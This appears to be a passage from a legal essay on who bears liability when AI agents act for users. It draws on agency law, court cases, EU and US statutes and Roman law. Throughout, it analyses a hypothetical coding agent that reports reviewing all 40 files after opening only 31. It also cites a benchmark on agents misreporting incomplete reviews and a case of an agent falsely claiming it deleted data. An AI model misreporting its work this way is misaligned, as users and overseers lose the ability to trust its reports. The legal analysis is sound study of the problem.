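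Samir Chopra and Laurence White reject the premise that a legal agent must be a person. An agent needs so little legal capacity that even a child can be one, so perhaps a program could also have authority to act for its user without rights or duties of its own. Seng and Tan (2021) reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* that the child must still understand enough to consent, and that she is a person. Whether an AI agent understands enough is now at least debatable, so their reply depends mostly on the child being a person, which restates the rule that Chopra and White want to change.

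Companies raise a difficulty for the second premise, because they are artificial too. Seng and Tan answer that people stand behind every company, but people also stand behind every AI agent, so this can't be the whole difference. A better answer is that legislators made companies into persons and attached conditions, such as public disclosure of share capital, that help outsiders judge whether a company can pay. Legislators could do the same for AI agents but have not.

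Seng and Tan argued in 2021 that AI systems were too narrow to solve novel problems and so had no real autonomy. That description no longer fits AI. Their conclusion that AI systems are not legal agents still holds because, as they point out, even a conscious machine would not be a legal agent until the law recognised it as a person.

For now, the law treats a program as an *instrumentality*, or tool, of whoever uses it. The Restatement's example is a dog trained by its owner to fetch beer from a shop on credit. The owner has to pay for the beer even if the dog goes without being told. An employer can sometimes avoid liability because an employee was off on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott concludes that a user can't make that excuse for a program, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

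This rule protects outsiders well. If the team's AI agent tells a customer that all the code went through review, the team has in effect said so itself. The rule does much less for the team when the agent misleads the team itself. Unlike the owner of a fax machine, the team relies on its tool to report what it did. To recover its own losses, the team has to seek compensation from the companies that made and sold the agent.

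### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to argue that its chatbot should be responsible for its own actions. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

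The tribunal treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because companies are normally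 liable for what their representatives tell customers.

The decision has little authority as a precedent. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used. It also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a company that could show the tribunal a clear disclaimer might do better. Air Canada also knew the fares that its chatbot misdescribed, whereas the company that trained the team's AI agent has never seen the 40 files.

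### Who pays for the nine files

Suppose one company developed the model, another sells a coding agent built on it, and the team subscribes to that agent. A defect in one of the nine unopened files costs the team $10,000 and shuts down a customer's online shop for a day. The table shows the likely legal position in common-law countries, though details vary.

| Legal ground | Team against the seller | Team against the developer | Customer against the team |
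|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Possible, but the terms may exclude or cap the claim | Usually no contract | Strong if the team promised reviewed code |
| Negligence | Hard, because the loss is purely financial and fault is difficult to prove | Harder still, because the developer is further removed | The loss is also financial, but the team skipped an easy check |
| Misrepresentation | Depends on whether the report counts as the seller's statement | Weak, unless the developer's own publicity was misleading | Strong if the team said that all the code went through review |
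| Consumer protection | Mainly covers misleading advertising | Mainly covers misleading advertising | Unlikely, since the customer is a business |
| Product liability | Usually excludes a business's financial loss | Usually excludes a business's financial loss | Usually excludes a business's financial loss |

A negotiated contract would be the team's best protection. The seller could promise a list of every file the agent opened and agree to pay if the list was wrong. But the team has probably accepted standard terms. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes how AI providers use such terms to cap their liability, require arbitration and rule out class actions. Courts generally uphold them if the customer consented, and challenging them is expensive. If the terms limit compensation to the fees paid, and the team has paid $200, it can recover at most $200, or 2% of its loss.

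Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Careless statements are an important exception, and Moffatt recovered part of the price of two flights under it. The team would also have to prove that someone was at fault. The trace easily proves that the report was false, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained or tested the model carelessly.

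Seng and Tan think courts can cope with this. A judge can order a company to hand over its records, and can sometimes infer carelessness from the kind of accident that rarely happens without it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues are less hopeful in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, because the same harmful output could result from poor testing, from a danger the developer knew about and ignored, or from a deliberate compromise to avoid something worse. Outsiders can't tell these apart without internal records. AI agents also lack an accepted standard of care like the ones that licensing boards, insurers and malpractice cases have produced for surgeons.

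The OverclaimBench results could help either side in a lawsuit. A developer looks careless if it knew how often agents misreport incomplete reviews and still sold its model for file reviews without a warning. A team that relied on an unchecked report also looks careless if it could have read the same research, and a court might reduce the team's damages for that reason.

Misrepresentation raises the question of whose statement the report is. If the AI agent is purely the team's tool, the team has misled itself. Seng and Tan avoid a similar problem in analysing eBay auctions, where the buyer, the seller and eBay can each have their own automated tool. They argue that whoever gives a tool mistaken instructions should bear the loss, and that eBay should bear the loss from malfunctions. By the same logic, the team would be responsible if it had accidentally listed only 31 files in its instructions.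 The company selling the agent would be responsible if the agent had the full list and falsely claimed to have finished it. This division seems fair, but it is drawn by analogy and is not settled law.

The team is unlikely to prove fraud, because nobody at either company knew about the nine files. It would have a stronger case if the seller had advertised that its agent "reads every file", since people wrote and approved that claim. American regulators have concentrated on claims of this kind. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies such as DoNotPay, which exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do. The Commission can also act against unfair practices, but it isn't clear how it would apply this power to AI agents.

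Some scholars would hold AI companies liable as employers are for their employees' wrongs. Employers are liable only for acts within the scope of the job, and Cheong and colleagues doubt that the tests for scope suit software. For example, courts ask whether the employee was pursuing personal aims. *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests it would be more natural to treat everything an AI agent does as part of its job, which would make the provider fully responsible.

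The customer has a much simpler case against the team, which said without checking that all the code had gone through review. So the team may be the only party that has to pay, even though it was misled too.

### What current statutes add

European law will soon make some claims easier to prove. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court presumes that the product was defective. Cheong and colleagues consider such presumptions a good response to the problem that the company knows more than the injured person.

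The Directive wouldn't help the team, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property, or lost data. It also excludes property used only for work. But if the defect in the unopened file wiped a consumer's family photographs, the Directive would make the team liable as the maker of the software, and the AI agent's false report would be no defence. Makers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that wouldn't apply here because an engineer could have found this defect in an afternoon.

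The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

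An ordinary code review is not a high-risk use, so these rules would not help the team. Even where they apply, they require companies to keep a log but not to check the agent's report against it. Genasci Smith and colleagues criticize the Act more broadly for sorting systems by their intended use, because an agent with access to someone's email, bank account and calendar can cause harm that falls outside every listed category.

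The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which was still a discussion draft when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August. The act would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

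### What a user knows about an unread trace

The imputation rule covers only legal agents, so the law doesn't automatically treat the team as knowing what an AI agent finds. But the AI agent's trace is on the team's own computer and shows that nine files remain unopened.

Ignoring all unread records would reward companies for not reading them, but treating every unread record as the company's knowledge would mean that a company running thousands of agents legally knew millions of lines that no one could read.

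The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program designed by one of its directors, Mr Boonen. On 19 April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems left the market almost empty and triggered automatic orders to buy the currency ether for some customers at the best available price. That price came from B2C2's program, whose fallback was about 10 bitcoin for each ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. The trades went through, but Quoine cancelled them and B2C2 sued.

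Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known, or should have known, that such a mistake would occur. No one at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the court examined the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of the buyer's mistake.

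The court accepted that Boonen had no such plan. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken only about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine lost, although one judge dissented on the question of mistake.

This approach suits *deterministic* programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so the programmer's choices explain what the program does. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes the trial judge, who expressly framed the test in terms of such programs. An AI agent may open 31 files in one run and 40 in the next, and nobody at the developer chose the words "all 40 files". A court that looked only for a programmer who knew about the nine unopened files would not find one.

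The court's discussion of kinds of knowledge is more helpful. The court treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, and described *constructive knowledge* as what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. These rules concerned mistakes in contracts, so they apply to a false report only by analogy. The table shows how they might apply if the team tells a customer that all 40 files went through review.

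| What the team did | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Read that the agent had opened only 31 files | Actual knowledge |
| Dismissed a warning about unopened files because it suspected what the details would show | Actual knowledge, through wilful blindness |
| Never ran a script that would have counted the files in seconds | Probably constructive knowledge |
| Missed one odd result in a trace thousands of lines long | Probably no knowledge |

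On this view, a user is responsible for what a routine check would have revealed, so users would be expected to know more as checking tools improve. The same test should apply to the seller. If its own monitoring regularly flags false claims of complete reviews, it can't credibly say it didn't know its agent made such claims.

Rules about knowledge can also discourage people from keeping records. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that AI providers facing liability may discard their logs, and that they can ask users to approve an agent's actions afterwards so that any harm looks like the user's own decision. Under agency law, however, approval from a team that clicked "accept" after reading a false report would not count, because the team did not know the material facts.

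A customer might also tell the team's AI agent directly about a defect. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a company can receive an electronic message even if no individual is aware of it. The customer can therefore argue that they notified the team, without proving that the AI agent knew anything.

### How far to follow agency law

Even if AI agents can't owe an agent's duties, developers could build those duties into their products. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They don't want to give software legal personality or manage it with rewards and penalties designed for people. Many limits on an agent's authority can instead come from *APIs*, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. For example, a payment company's API can reject any refund over $100,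 whatever the agent decides.

Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models with loyalty and conflicts of interest in mind, which they think computer science has neglected. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that the field has also neglected third parties who deal with an agent.

In the 40-file review, a developer could build the duty to inform into the harness, which would add a list of unopened files to every report. This would help the team more than a lawsuit, because the list would arrive before the release. But a developer has to want to build this feature, and Desai and Riedl's approach gives the team no compensation if the feature fails.

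Cheong and colleagues think the comparison with human agents fails for more basic reasons. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the developer, the seller and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The duty to inform also assumes that agents can reliably tell what they know. In one case they cite, an AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. AI agents are also bad at telling users in advance what a job will cost, because the amount of text a model processes can vary thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task.

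These are good reasons not to rely on an AI agent's account of how carefully it worked. They matter less for a claim about how many files it opened, because the harness records this and the model doesn't need to examine itself.

Cheong and colleagues propose that legislators divide responsibility among the companies involved. For certain kinds of harm, a company might be liable without proof of fault, or have to disprove fault if it controls the evidence. Kolt also calls for new legal and technical infrastructure, based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility means people outside the developer can find out which agents are operating and what they have done. Alan Chan and colleagues, whose work Kolt cites, have examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for this purpose. Visibility makes liability more practical, since the team could prove its case much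 more easily if the seller had to keep a log and hand it over.

Many legal rules are also hard to apply to AI agents because they depend on what someone knew or intended. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the view that AI systems have no intentions. They argue that the law should judge these systems by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted the same way, and hold the people and companies that design and use them responsible. If an agent reported that it had reviewed all 40 files but its log showed only 31, a court could ask whether a competent reviewer would have written that report, without having to decide whether the agent believed it. The court would still need a standard for harder cases, such as how thoroughly an agent should test a fix before calling it finished.

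Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, beginning in sectors such as health care and finance. They think it will take legislation or regulation, because courts are unlikely to find an ordinary agency relationship where the user lacks direct control. The companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
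- stop the agent from steering users towards the company's own products against their interests
- use the data the agent collects only for the user's task, unless the user agrees to something else
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

This duty would address an AI agent that books an expensive hotel because its maker earns a commission. It would do little about the nine unopened files, because an agent can misreport its work without any commercial conflict of interest. It might become relevant if the agent stopped early because the seller had secretly limited its computing time to save money.

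Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose requiring companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, including financial damage and major departures from a user's instructions. That could reveal patterns in agents' false reports that no single customer would notice.

### Giving the agent money or insurance

Others would change the law so that an AI agent could itself be liable. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that recognising sophisticated programs as legal agents would mainly protect the people who use and deal with them, and would not be about granting rights to software. In 2017, the European Parliament proposed a special legal status for the most advanced robots, with registration and compulsory insurance. Seng and Tan discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Emad Dahiyat to require businesses to set up companies through which their AI agents would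 operate.

A separate fund could make claims easier, because the team could collect from it by showing that the agent made a false report and caused a loss, without proving which company was at fault. But the team would first have to identify the agent. If a lead agent passes ten files to each of four subagents, all running the same model for a few minutes, it isn't obvious whether they have one fund or five. Seng and Tan raise a similar problem, that one artificial agent can consist of several others.

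A fund could also protect the seller rather than the team. If the seller put $1,000 into the agent's fund and had no further liability, the team would have to bear $9,000 of its $10,000 loss. The seller would then have less reason to improve the agent. Compulsory insurance avoids much of this problem if the insurer has to cover the full loss, and it doesn't require the agent to be a legal person, just as compulsory car insurance doesn't require the car to be one.

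### Roman slaves who managed businesses

The idea of a separate fund dates back to Roman law. Roman owners often put enslaved people in charge of shops, ships and moneylending, although a slave couldn't own property or be sued. People who did business with them therefore needed a claim against the owner, and the jurist Gaius described several such claims in his second-century textbook, the *Institutes*.

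Under Roman law, an owner who appointed a slave to run a business was fully liable for debts the slave incurred in running it. For other dealings, the owner was normally liable only up to the value of the *peculium*, plus any benefit he had received from the deal. The *peculium* was a fund that the slave managed but the owner legally owned. The owner could first deduct from it whatever the slave owed him. If the fund held 1,000 sesterces and the slave owed the owner 300, a creditor could recover at most 700 from it.

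Roman law also had a way to reward honest accounts. An owner's will could free a slave on the condition that he "renders accounts", which meant giving an honest account of the business and paying any balance he owed. If the heir blocked the accounting to keep the slave from going free, the law treated the condition as met.

In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), Ugo Pagallo suggests a "digital peculium", a fund from which people harmed by a robot could be paid. The comparison with Roman slavery is useful only as an example of legal technique. Enslaved people were human beings whom Roman law wrongly treated as property, and they reported to their owners under the threat of violence. They knew what they had sold and had good reason to want their freedom. As far as we know, an AI agent has no comparable interest in freedom, so promising it freedom would not make its reports more honest.

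The rules on owners' liability carry over more easily to AI agents, because they didn't depend on what the slave wanted. Under these rules, a team that appointed an AI agent to deal with its customers would be fully liable to them, much as it is under modern law.

Roman law gave less protection to an owner whose manager deceived him. Sellers in the slave markets had to disclose certain faults, such as a habit of running away, and a buyer could return a slave if the seller had not disclosed one. But the jurist Pomponius, cited in Justinian's *Digest*, noted that this rule did not cover lying, so a buyer who wanted an honest manager had to get the seller to promise that the slave was honest.
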